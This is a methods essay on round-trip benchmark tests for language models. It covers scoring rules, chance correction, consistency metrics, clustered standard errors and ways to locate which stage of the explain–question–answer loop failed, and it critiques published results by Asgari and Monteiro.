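Real errors aren't independent, so answerers that judge individual options equally well can get quite different exact-match scores. With ten options per question, an answerer that judges 97% of options correctly makes three errors per ten questions on average. Exact match is 70% if each error falls on a different question, but it can be as high as 97% if the errors are concentrated on a few questions.

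Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *SATA-BENCH*, found a large gap of this kind on questions with several correct options. On average, more than 80% of the options that the leading models selected were correct, but the best model, o3, got only 41.8% of questions exactly right. Most models selected too few options. Including the number of correct options in the prompt raised the average exact-match rate of three models from 33.0% to 54.0%. These are older models and the questions mostly involved classifying long texts, so the numbers won't carry over to a round-trip test. But much of what looked like missing knowledge was uncertainty about when to stop selecting. Asgari and Monteiro's prompt doesn't give the number of correct options either, so the same could easily happen there.

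Partial credit is one way to soften the rule. Tan and colleagues use the Jaccard index. If P is the set of selected options and G is the set in the key,

Jaccard = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

which is the number of options in both sets divided by the number in at least one. A simpler measure is the share of options judged correctly, counting a false option left unselected as a correct judgment. For the graph theory key, A, C, D, G, I, the rules compare as follows:

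| Answer | Exact match | Jaccard | Share of options judged correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, C, D, G, I | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, G, I | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A, C, D, G, I, J | 0 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All ten options | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A coin flip for each option, on average | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The answer A, C, G, I misses only one of the options marked correct, complete graphs, which the printed explanation doesn't support. Exact match gives this answer zero, the same score as selecting all ten options. Partial credit scores the two differently, but it gives a third or a half of the marks to an answerer that chooses options by flipping coins.

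Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of scoring rule usually doesn't change which model comes out ahead. Switching from exact match to the Jaccard index, which gives partial credit, raised models' scores by a median of 9.2 points on questions about one video and 18.3 points on questions about several, but the ranking of models stayed almost the same. The average model scored 22.5 points lower on questions about several videos than on questions about one under exact match, and 13.3 points lower under the Jaccard index. The scoring rule is therefore unlikely to affect a claim that one model beats another, but it can affect a claim about how far a score fell.

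Exact match is a sensible main score for a round-trip test because it's easy to understand and hard to achieve by guessing. Reporting the Jaccard index next to it takes no extra effort, and a large difference between the two suggests that the answerer is missing single options rather than whole questions.

### Correcting for chance

Scores from different formats become more comparable after chance correction. If a is the observed score and c is the score that guessing would get,

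corrected score = (a − c) / (1 − c)

so guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. A score of 0.75 becomes 0.50 on yes-or-no questions, 0.67 on questions with one correct option out of four, and stays at 0.75 on questions with ten options and any number correct. If the formats are mixed, c is the average chance of success across the questions. It also depends on the prompt. Once an answerer knows that exactly five of ten options are correct, there are 252 possible answers left instead of 1,023.

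Corrected scores can be negative. Mancoridis and Hitzig, who use the same formula, report −0.44 for Mistral Large on a test in which a model produces something that is not an example of a concept and then judges whether it is one. A score that far below zero comes from the model's tendency to disagree with itself, not from chance.

The formula corrects only for blind guessing. An answerer that eliminates options because they contain "exclusively" keeps all the credit it gains that way. The formula also doesn't correct for shared errors. A model that has wrongly learned that spring tides are named after the season isn't guessing when it picks that answer twice.

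### Rewording the questions

Asgari and Monteiro also tested whether an answer survives a change of wording. From the model's answers to each question and its three rewordings, they computed an Answer Consistency Score:

ACS = 1 − (|U| − 1) / |A|

Here |A| is the number of answers collected, four in this case, and |U| is the number of different answers among them. If all four are the same, the score is 1 − 0/4 = 1.

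The paper states that the score is 0 when all the answers are different, which is wrong. Four different answers give 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, and the minimum for |A| answers is 1/|A|. A score of 0.85 is a weaker result on a scale that starts at 0.25 than on one that starts at 0. Replacing |A| in the denominator with |A| − 1 would make the minimum 0.

The score also ignores how the answers are divided. Three answers of A and one of B give 0.75, and so do two of each, although the first model has a clear favourite and the second is evenly split. Counting the share of pairs that agree separates them:

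| Four answers | ACS | ACS with corrected scale | Share of pairs that agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A, A, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, A, A, B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A, A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing affects this score too. A model that flips a coin on yes-or-no questions can give at most two different answers, so its ACS is never below 0.75 and averages 0.78. On questions with 1,023 possible answers, a guesser would score close to 0.25. When a question has several correct options, dropping one letter out of five counts as a completely different answer. If the experimenter shuffles the options separately for each wording, the program has to translate the letters back before comparing them.

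The rewording is also fairly mild. In the graph theory example, the model reworded only the opening sentence, and the options contain nearly all the content. A model that reads almost the same text four times should give the same answer each time. In one version, though, the reader has to explain graph theory "as a mathematical framework for understanding relationships and connections". On a strict reading, that makes the option about Euler and the Königsberg bridges irrelevant, so a model could reasonably drop it. Rewording the options as well would make the test stricter, but it would also create more chances to change the meaning by accident.

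A stable answer can be wrong. An answerer that traces the name "spring tide" to the season in all four versions gets a perfect ACS, but also four misses if the key has the real origin. It would be more informative to report the shares of questions where all four answers match the key, where all four give the same other answer, and where the answers vary. Four identical misses mean that the model reliably answers differently from its key, and repeating the question won't remove the mismatch.

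### How uncertain the score is

Suppose a model matches the key on 80% of questions, in a test with 280 topics and 20 questions per topic, counting each wording as a question. That is 5,600 answers. If they were all independent, the standard error (roughly, how far the score would typically move if the experimenter repeated the test with other topics of the same kind) would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,600) ≈ 0.005

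or about 0.5 percentage points. A 95% interval would run about one point either side of 80%.

But the answers aren't independent. Twenty questions on a topic come from the same explanation, and a model that is confused about the topic will probably miss several of them. The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out a correction for this, the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. For m questions per topic,

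design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between answers on the same topic. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers on different topics, and 1 if the model always gets a whole topic right or a whole topic wrong. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the 5,600 answers are worth about 836 independent ones.

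| Correlation within topics | Design effect | Standard error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.4 |

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and measured values vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark built on industrial maintenance rules, has about 45 questions per rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, which makes the interval roughly six times wider than if the questions were independent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how the difference between two models varies across MMLU-Pro subjects, and the median correlation within a subject was 0.001. A topic like graph theory is broader than a single maintenance rule but much narrower than a subject like mathematics.

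The rewordings raise the correlation within a topic. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated judgments of the same item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and four wordings of a question are probably almost as redundant. If the correlation is 0.9 between wordings of the same question and about 0.19 between different questions on a topic, the average within a topic is 0.3, so that value seems plausible for this design.

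Nobody has to assume a value after running the test, because the data contain it. Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error, which adds up how far the answers within each topic miss the overall average together:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE₀ is the standard error under independence, n is the number of answers, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers, i and j, on the same topic. When every topic has the same number of questions, you can get practically the same result by computing one score per topic, taking the standard deviation of the 280 scores, and dividing by √280. Miller found clustered standard errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the usual ones on three real benchmarks.

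A limited budget is better spent on more topics than on more questions per topic. With ρ = 0.3, even unlimited extra questions on the same 280 topics would reduce the standard error only from 1.4 to 1.3 points. Using 560 topics with five questions each would reduce it to 1.1 points, with half as many answers. Rewordings are useful for measuring stability but do little to make the main score more precise.

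Comparing two models is harder in a round-trip test than in an ordinary benchmark. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question, which removes much of the noise if the same questions are hard for both. In a round-trip test each model normally writes its own questions, so the results can't be subtracted question by question. The experimenter can still subtract them topic by topic if both models had the same topic list.

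When more than two models are compared, each additional comparison is another chance for a difference due to luck to look real. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly by the usual standard, but only three did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

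Scores for single categories are much less certain than the overall score. A category with 20 topics has 400 answers, and with the same assumptions its standard error is 5.2 points, so a measured score of 80% is compatible with a true score of about 70% to 90%. That interval is probably too narrow, because clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they also fail for clustered questions. A category of particular interest, such as law, should have at least 50 topics of its own.

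## Reading the first published results

Asgari and Monteiro ran the loop on five models from 2024 and concluded that it can rank models without a test set and that models can explain topics they don't properly understand. The published numbers don't support either conclusion well, mainly because each model answered only the questions it had written itself.

### The experiment and its numbers

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 405B. Each model explained the 280 concepts, 20 for each of the 14 MMLU-Pro categories, and gave 5,600 answers, including answers to reworded questions.

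The paper shows accuracy only in charts. In a scatter plot, the axis labels run from 30% to 70% for the loop and from 50% to 90% for MMLU-Pro, so the typical gap is probably about 20 points.

A second chart gives accuracy by subject, with a solid bar for MMLU-Pro and a hatched bar for what Asgari and Monteiro call "adjusted accuracy", which they adjusted "since new questions are added". The hatched bars could show accuracy on the new questions alone, or on the old and new questions together. MMLU-Pro has about 860 questions per category and the loop has 400, so if a model got 75% on MMLU-Pro and its hatched bar is at 60%, its accuracy in the loop is 60% under the first interpretation and 28% under the second. The first seems more likely, because the text describes the hatched bars as results under the new test. If the bars do combine both sets, and the scatter plot uses the same numbers,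 some of the correlation between the two tests comes from counting the same MMLU-Pro answers twice.

The stability scores are clearer, because the paper has a full table of them. From each average we can work out limits on how often a model changed its answer when the question was reworded:

| Model | Average stability | Questions with at least one changed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 4% to 12% |
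| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 7% to 20% |
| Llama 405B | 0.92 | 11% to 32% |
| o1-preview | 0.91 | 12% to 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.85 | 20% to 60% |

Asgari and Monteiro conclude that even the best models struggle to stay consistent across rewordings. That may be fair for Gemini, but Claude gave the same answer all four times on at least 88% of its questions. If its accuracy was 70% or lower, as the scatter plot suggests, more than half of its wrong answers were on questions where its answer never changed, so they weren't random slips. They could come from wrong answer keys, a habit of selecting too few options, or beliefs that contradict its explanations.

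### Ranking models without a test set

The evidence for the ranking claim is a correlation of r = 0.361 (p = 0.003) between accuracy in the loop and accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Asgari and Monteiro called this correlation strong in their January 2025 abstract but moderate in the results section of the same paper. In their abstract for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, they also called it moderate but still claimed that the test can rank models.

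Squaring r gives 0.13, so MMLU-Pro scores account for about 13% of the variance in loop scores. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, then for two points picked at random from the scatter plot, the one with the higher MMLU-Pro score also has the higher loop score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

What are the points, though? The paper doesn't specify, but the p-value gives it away, since it depends only on r and the number of points n, through

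t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Each point in the scatter plot is almost certainly one model's result in one subject. The chart by subject has 13 categories (computer science is missing for some reason), so five models would give 65 points. With r = 0.361, 65 points give p = 0.0031, which matches the 0.00315 printed under the plot, allowing for rounding of r. Five points (one per model) would give p = 0.55, 13 points (one per subject) would give 0.23, and 70 points would give 0.0021.

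This matters because subjects differ much more than models do. *MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, lists results from which we can recover the MMLU-Pro scores of four of the five models. Model averages range from 67.0% for Gemini to 76.4% for Claude, while subject averages range from about 55% in engineering to 86% in biology. Differences between the 13 subjects account for about 82% of the variance in these scores, and differences between models for about 14%.

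The correlation could therefore arise mostly because models score higher in biology than in law on both tests. A loop that ranked the models at random within each subject could still produce it. To support the ranking claim, each point would have to represent one model, and with five models r would need to be about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.361 would need 30 models to be significant.

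Asgari and Monteiro also compare the rankings directly, with a grid that marks each subject in which a model has the same rank on both tests. Gemini has the most matches and GPT-4o the fewest, but the text gives no totals. Two random rankings of five models would match in a fifth of the cells on average.

A larger sample wouldn't fix the underlying problem, which is that each model sits a different exam. Suppose model A writes easy questions and model B writes hard ones:

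| | A's questions | B's questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A answers | 80% | 50% |
| Model B answers | 90% | 65% |

B does better than A on both sets of questions. But the loop scores each model only on its own questions, where A gets 80% and B gets 65%, so it ranks A first.

Models seem to fit a test to their own abilities. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, then translate each other's texts into English and score the translations. Each model came first on its own benchmark. When a model had to write a reference translation along with the text, it wrote texts that it could translate better. This is worrying for a loop where the question writer produces the question and the answer key together. The researchers expect less of this bias in languages the models know well, so it may be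 weaker in English.

### The gap as evidence about comprehension

The second conclusion is that the gap between explaining and answering reveals "fundamental limitations" in how models represent knowledge and reason. But the experiment has no measure of how good the explanations were. The gap that Asgari and Monteiro report is between the loop and MMLU-Pro, and the two tests differ in several other ways:

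| | MMLU-Pro | The loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of questions | Existing question sets and a website of science problems | The model under test |
| Correct options | One | One or several |
| Checking | Two rounds of expert review | None reported |
| Prompt | Usually five worked examples with reasoning | The question and an answer format |

Any of these could lower a score. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *MMLU-Pro* that reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on their benchmark by 19 points, about the size of the whole gap. Reasoning may matter less in the loop, whose questions are closer to plain recall. It lowered scores on the older MMLU benchmark, which is mostly recall. Nobody checked the loop's questions the way experts checked those for MMLU-Pro. The experts found 844 incorrect answers and 2,266 supposedly wrong options that were correct, and most of that material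 came from existing exams and textbooks.

The best evidence on format comes from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues. They took the MMLU-Pro questions and added an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to 7,871 of the 12,032. In 3,718 of these, the new option was the right answer. The models didn't have to explain anything, yet their scores fell:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | With the added options | Drop in points |
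| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 67.9% | 8.5 |
| Llama 405B | 72.1% | 62.6% | 9.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.0% | 56.8% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 60.6% | 14.3 |

One question asks which number multiplied by 4 equals 36. The options include 9, 36/4, and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". Of these four models, only Claude picked "both", and the others picked 9. Presumably those three could do the arithmetic but lost the point because they stopped at the first correct option. The loop's format is more demanding because any combination of letters can be correct, and exact-match scoring would lower the results further.

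A 20-point drop looks surprising, because a model ought to find its own questions easier than someone else's. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this advantage by having seven models write benchmarks and comparing each model's score, relative to the average model, with its relative score on a human-made benchmark. Models did better on their own benchmarks, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge, where 1 is the average model's score. However, most of that advantage came from wrong labels. When a model labelled human-written questions and then answered them, repeating its labelling mistakes alone raised its relative score by 0.092 and 0.055. Knowing the material one has chosen to ask about seems to help only a little, and a switch to questions with several correct answers could easily outweigh it.

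So the gap is compatible with poor comprehension, but it would probably appear without it.

### The low place of o1-preview and the larger drops

Asgari and Monteiro report that GPT-4o did best overall, closely followed by Claude, and that o1-preview fell short of both. They found this interesting because OpenAI designed o1-preview for reasoning. There are at least four possible explanations:

- It wrote harder questions. A model that reasons before it writes may come up with subtler wrong options, and then has to deal with them itself.
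- It disagreed with bad keys. In the graph theory question, a careful answerer might reject the option that calls cycles "fundamental" to connectedness, and under exact match that would cost it the whole question.
- The settings worked against it. The paper doesn't report temperatures or reply limits, and long reasoning can use up the space for an answer.
- It really was less consistent. Its stability score of 0.91 fits this, but also fits a higher temperature.

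On the shared questions of MMLU-Pro+, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that o1-preview beat the other models in most subjects, while GPT-4o was behind both Claude and Llama. So o1-preview probably wasn't just bad at questions with more than one correct answer. This result doesn't rule out real inconsistency, because MMLU-Pro+ doesn't test models on their own explanations.

Asgari and Monteiro also highlight that models with higher MMLU-Pro scores had larger drops in the loop, but their examples compare subjects rather than models. Scores fell a lot in biology and psychology, where models start high, and less in law and engineering. They suggest that high benchmark scores hide shallow understanding.

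But two weakly correlated tests will show this pattern whatever they measure. The drop is the MMLU-Pro score minus the loop score. If the two sets of scores have a similar spread, as the axes of the scatter plot suggest, a correlation of 0.361 means that each extra point on MMLU-Pro goes with only 0.36 more points in the loop, so the drop grows by 0.64 points. Models score about 30 points higher in biology than in law on MMLU-Pro, so we'd expect the drop in biology to be about 19 points larger, without assuming anything about comprehension.

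The tests also differ in the kinds of questions they use for each subject. Wang and colleagues attribute the low engineering scores on MMLU-Pro largely to questions that need long derivations and calculations. A question drawn from a page about heat exchangers is more likely to be about what one is, so much of what makes engineering hard on the benchmark is missing from the loop. Law scores barely moved in MMLU-Pro+ either, with four of the five models in that paper's table changing by less than 4 points, so a small change in law doesn't need an explanation specific to the loop.

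Leaked questions are another possible explanation. Yuan and colleagues found that some models' scores on human-made benchmarks were inflated because the questions had been in their training data. New questions remove that advantage, so scores would fall most for the models and subjects that had benefited most. Such a drop would be a good reason to use new questions, but it wouldn't show that a model fails to understand its own explanations.

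### A common pool of questions

All five models were superseded long ago. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, with 92.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 78.4%, and the better of two GPT-4o versions scores 74.1%. The top 50 models are within seven points of each other, and Vals AI no longer tests new releases because the scores no longer distinguish between models. Anyone repeating the experiment would need a harder benchmark. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a run of the full loop on 2026 models.

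A better version of the experiment would have each model answer the other models' questions as well as its own. The five models each wrote 1,400 questions before rewording, or 7,000 in total. Without the rewordings, having all five answer every question would take 35,000 answers, a quarter more than the 28,000 that Asgari and Monteiro collected.

The result would be a five-by-five version of the table for models A and B. Each column shows how hard one model's questions are, and each row shows how well one model answers. To rank the models, the experimenter should leave out each model's answers to its own questions, since those include the shared errors. The interesting cases for the claim about comprehension are those where a model explains a point correctly but then misses a question about it whose answer key has been confirmed, especially if the other models get the question right.

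Someone also has to check the answer keys. *Ask-E* (2026) points out that a benchmark written by a model can only test weaker models, because a stronger one loses points wherever it corrects the writer's mistakes. One easy improvement is to let the models check each other. Yuan and colleagues had each model reconsider its keys after seeing the other models' answers, mixed the models' topics and wording, and gave more weight to the more reliable benchmarks. The average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. But this wouldn't catch a mistake that all the models share, so a person with a reference book should still check at least a sample of the keys.

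## Working out which stage failed

Low full-loop accuracy doesn't identify which stage failed. Asgari and Monteiro describe it as a diagnostic tool, "pinpointing areas for improvement", and in support they list three things that can lower the score: wrong or incomplete explanations, badly constructed questions, and weak reasoning in the answers. That list is a good reason to doubt the claim, because any of the three faults can produce a score of 70%, so the experimenter can't tell from the score whether to rewrite a prompt or blame the model.

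Other chains have the same problem. If a sentence is garbled after being translated into French and back, either translation may be at fault. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a system of eight language model agents, each working on the output of the one before, and acknowledges that no measure of the final result shows which agent was responsible. The system's logs gave some evidence about three of the eight, but they couldn't show what would have happened with a different agent in one position. Finding that out requires changing one stage and holding the others fixed.

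### Why one number isn't enough

Suppose the answer key is true with probability k and the closed-book answer is true with probability a, and errors in one are independent of errors in the other. Both are true with probability ak, and then they match. Both are false with probability (1 − a)(1 − k), and then they match only if they are false in the same way, which happens with some probability s. So

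full-loop accuracy = ak + s(1 − a)(1 − k)

When s = 0.5, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73 if 90% of keys and 80% of answers are true. Swapping the two percentages gives the same accuracy because the formula is symmetric in a and k. Accuracy is also 0.73 if all the keys and 73% of the answers are true, or if all the answers and 73% of the keys are true.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides data that can help estimate a realistic value for s. On a leaderboard with four options per question, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company, so it is probably higher still when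 one model writes both the key and the answer.

In the example above, raising s from 0 to 1 only raises accuracy from 0.72 to 0.74. The assumption of independence matters much more. If the answer is false on every question where the key is false, then 80% of questions have both true and 10% have both false. With s still at 0.5, accuracy is 0.85 instead of 0.73, although neither the keys nor the answers have improved.

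Statisticians can sometimes recover error rates without any ground truth. Vets face this problem when they test foxes for a tapeworm and no test is perfect. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives a condition from Hui and Walter for when it is possible. With R tests and S populations that have different infection rates,

S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1)

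Two tests therefore need two populations, but one population is enough for three tests. The key and the answer act as two tests, so an experimenter would need either two batches of true-or-false statements with different shares of true ones, or a second answerer as a third test. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, developed a related method for larger groups of classifiers.

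The case of three models and true-or-false questions is simple enough to do by hand. Assume each model is as accurate on true statements as on false ones, and let b = 2a − 1, so that b is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfection. If errors are independent, models i and j agree with probability (1 + bᵢbⱼ)/2. The three agreement rates then give the three products b₁b₂, b₁b₃ and b₂b₃, and

b₁² = (b₁b₂)(b₁b₃) / (b₂b₃)

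Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which in turn give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without an answer key.

The method gives wrong estimates when models share misconceptions. Suppose the true accuracies are unchanged, but models 1 and 2 make some of the same mistakes and so agree 80% of the time instead of 74%. The formula now estimates their accuracies at 95% and 84%, which is too high because it treats their shared mistakes as evidence that they are right. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns of this kind of bias in medical tests, which often measure the same thing in similar ways. In a round-trip test the key and the answer often come from the same model, so independence isn't a reasonable assumption, and someone has to check at least some questions against ground truth.

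### Controls, in the order to run them

The easiest control is to ask every question again in a fresh session and change nothing else. If a miss becomes a match, the model's answers vary between runs, and the original miss means little. If the answer stays the same over several repeats, the cause is systematic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* asked each question eight times and counted a model as able to answer it only if more than half of the gradable answers were correct, which is a sensible rule here too. The repeats should use the original temperature because, as Novikova and colleagues point out, sampling at a high temperature makes models choose unlikely words, which exaggerates their inconsistency.

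Repeating only the misses biases the result. Suppose the model is right half the time on each of 200 questions. About 100 will be misses in the first run, and about 50 of those will match on a second attempt by luck. About 50 of the original matches would also have turned into misses, but they never get a second attempt. Repeating comes before any change to the test because an experimenter who doesn't know how many misses disappear on their own will credit those repairs to the next change.

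The next control is open-book answering. The answerer sees the explanation, is told to rely on it alone, and may reply that it doesn't settle the question. If the answer now matches the key, the key follows from the explanation, so either closed-book recall failed or the explanation is wrong. If the answer still doesn't match, the problem is probably in the question or its key.

After that, a person checks the explanation and the key against a reference source. This step takes the most work, but the open-book results reduce it, because a question that fails open-book needs repair whatever the truth is. If the explanation is true and the key is false, the question writer introduced the error. If both are false in the same way, the explainer made the error. If both are true, the closed-book answer is false and the answerer made the error.

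Replacing the question writer tests whether a question's wording or options caused a wrong answer. The new model should get the same explanation and write a question about the same sentence, or it might pick an easier fact. If the answerer does well on the new questions, the old ones were probably at fault. But a single replacement question is weak evidence, since the new model can also write flawed questions. The best system that Villa and colleagues tested got top marks for fewer than half of its attempts.

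The last control is to give the unchanged questions to other answerers. If their answers match a verified key, the question is answerable and the original model failed to recall the fact. If they all answer incorrectly, the fact may be obscure, or the question may make no sense without the explanation.

This control should come after the ground-truth check because models can be wrong together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. So if five substitutes all reject a key in favour of the same option, that is a good reason to look the answer up, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong.

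### Crossing the models and the roles

Replacing one model shows the effect of one particular substitute. A full crossing tests every combination of models in the three roles. With two models, there are two explanations per topic, four sets of questions and eight sets of answers. Five models, 280 topics and five questions per set would take 35,000 questions and 175,000 answers, so two or three models and a smaller list of topics are more realistic.

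Here is an invented result for models X and Y, with accuracy in percent:

| Explainer | Question writer | X answers | Y answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | X | 77 | 79 |
| X | Y | 67 | 81 |
| Y | X | 75 | 77 |
| Y | Y | 65 | 79 |

Averaged over the other roles, Y scores 79 as an answerer and X scores 71. Questions written by X produce scores 4 points higher than questions written by Y, and X's explanations produce scores 2 points higher than Y's. An experimenter who ran only the ordinary loop would miss the gap in answering, because X would be answering its own, easier questions. They would have only the top-left and bottom-right scores, 77 and 79, and would conclude that the models are about equal.

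The roles also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on which model fills another. Y beats X by 2 points on X's questions and by 14 on Y's, so its 8-point lead is only an average. Each model does better on questions it wrote itself. This advantage could come from familiar wording, or from the model repeating errors in its own answer key.

*Generalizability theory* is a branch of statistics that splits the variation in scores between sources, such as the question writer and the answerer. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, distinguishes effects that shift all scores equally from effects that change their order. A question writer that lowers every answerer's score by 4 points doesn't change their ranking, but an interaction, in which its questions are harder for some answerers than for others, can reverse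 it.

Separating an interaction from noise takes repeated runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks scored by a model. With one run per combination, variation specific to that combination can't be distinguished from chance, so the researchers used three. A design also can't measure the effect of anything it never varies. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows this for a common reliability statistic. With one judge and one prompt, no later calculation can separate the judge's errors from the peculiarities of the responses it scores. The ordinary loop has the same flaw because one model fills all three roles.

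*EO-Agents* (Ghazanfari, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of two models in a three-stage system that proposes research ideas combining two NASA datasets. One model filters pairs of datasets, another writes a hypothesis for each remaining pair, and a third judges it. Either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled each role, which gave eight combinations, 160 hypotheses and 640 judgments. The choice of judge accounted for 25.1% of the variance in importance scores, while the choices of filter and hypothesis writer together accounted for 0.34%. As a judge, GPT-5.2 gave scores about 0.6 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did on a five-point scale.

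Scores for tractability, or how ready a hypothesis was to test, depended more on what the judge could see than on which judge was used. Adding descriptions of the datasets lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.36 and accounted for 15.8% of the variance, compared with 4.6% for the choice of judge. A round-trip test that tries different models in each role should therefore keep the information given to that role constant, or vary it deliberately.

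A stage can account for little of the variance and still work badly. The filter and the hypothesis writer contributed almost none because the two models did equally well or equally badly in those roles. For example, if X's and Y's explanations both contain the error that spring tides are named after the season, swapping the two models as explainers won't reveal it. Crossing models and roles can trace differences between models to a role, but it misses errors that all the models make.

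Xu and colleagues measured how a model's rank on its own test changes when it scores the translations as well as writing the texts. For each of three models, they compared its rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. When Claude Opus 4 only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, it ranked 0.09 places higher on its own test than on the others. When it also did the scoring, the gap was 0.55. The gap grew from 0.12 to 0.26 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.24 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1.

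A question writer in the loop also writes both the question and the answer key, and an experimenter can separate these jobs. Yuan and colleagues did so in their study of models that write benchmarks. When a model reworded human questions and the human keys were kept, its relative score rose by only 0.021 in mathematics and 0.006 in general knowledge. When it chose the questions and a different model supplied the keys, its relative score rose by 0.025 and 0.008. Both effects are small compared with the effect of the model's own wrong keys. If the same holds in the loop, having another model write the keys should remove most of the question writer's advantage.

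### Sorting 300 misses

Suppose a model explains 200 topics and answers five questions on each. The experimenter repeats every question and takes the most common answer. Out of 1,000 questions, 700 match the key and 300 don't. Open-book answering and a check against reference books then sort the misses:

| Finding | Misses | Share | Points to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer misses the key even open-book | 100 | 33% | The question |
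| The explanation is true and the closed-book answer is false | 140 | 47% | The answerer |
| The explanation is false and the closed-book answer is true | 60 | 20% | The explainer |

Of the 900 questions that passed the open-book check, the model answered 140 (about 16%) incorrectly even though its explanation was right. That is about half the 30% failure rate that the score of 70% suggests. In the 60 cases attributed to the explainer, the answerer made no error.

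In a miss, the explanation and the answer could also both be false, in different ways. The failure would then lie with both stages, but this example has no such misses.

An open-book miss doesn't always mean the question was bad, because the answerer may fail to work out what the explanation implies. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models the layout of a fictional map and asked about the relative positions of places on it. GPT-4o made no errors when the prompt listed coordinates, but got about 72% of the relations wrong when the prompt gave each place's distance and direction from the previous one. Both prompts contained enough information to answer every question. The newer o4-mini got at most about 3% wrong, so this problem is less of a concern with stronger models, but questions that combine several sentences of an explanation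 are still worth rechecking.

The answerer may also ignore the explanation. If it knows where the name "spring tide" comes from, it may give the real origin even though the explanation gives a false one. The miss is then counted among the 100 bad questions when it belongs with the explainer's 60 misses.

Bad questions can end up in the answerer's group too. A question like "Which of the two causes is stronger?" makes sense only with the explanation in view, so it passes the open-book check, and the failure is wrongly attributed to the closed-book answerer. The count of 140 is therefore probably too high.

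The 60, however, is probably too low. A false explanation produces a miss only if the answerer disagrees with it; otherwise it is counted among the 700 matches. If errors were independent, the formula above would give about 12 false explanations among those matches. But the same model is answering, so it may well repeat most of its false claims. If it repeats two out of three, there are 180 false explanations in total, and only 60 of them produced misses.

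Checking 200 explanations by hand is a lot of work, so an experimenter might sort a random sample of 50 misses instead. The answerer's share would then be 47%, give or take 14 points, even if the misses were independent. That is enough to tell whether the answerer is a major problem, but probably not whether it causes more misses than the questions do.

### Why a model explains a fact correctly and then misses it

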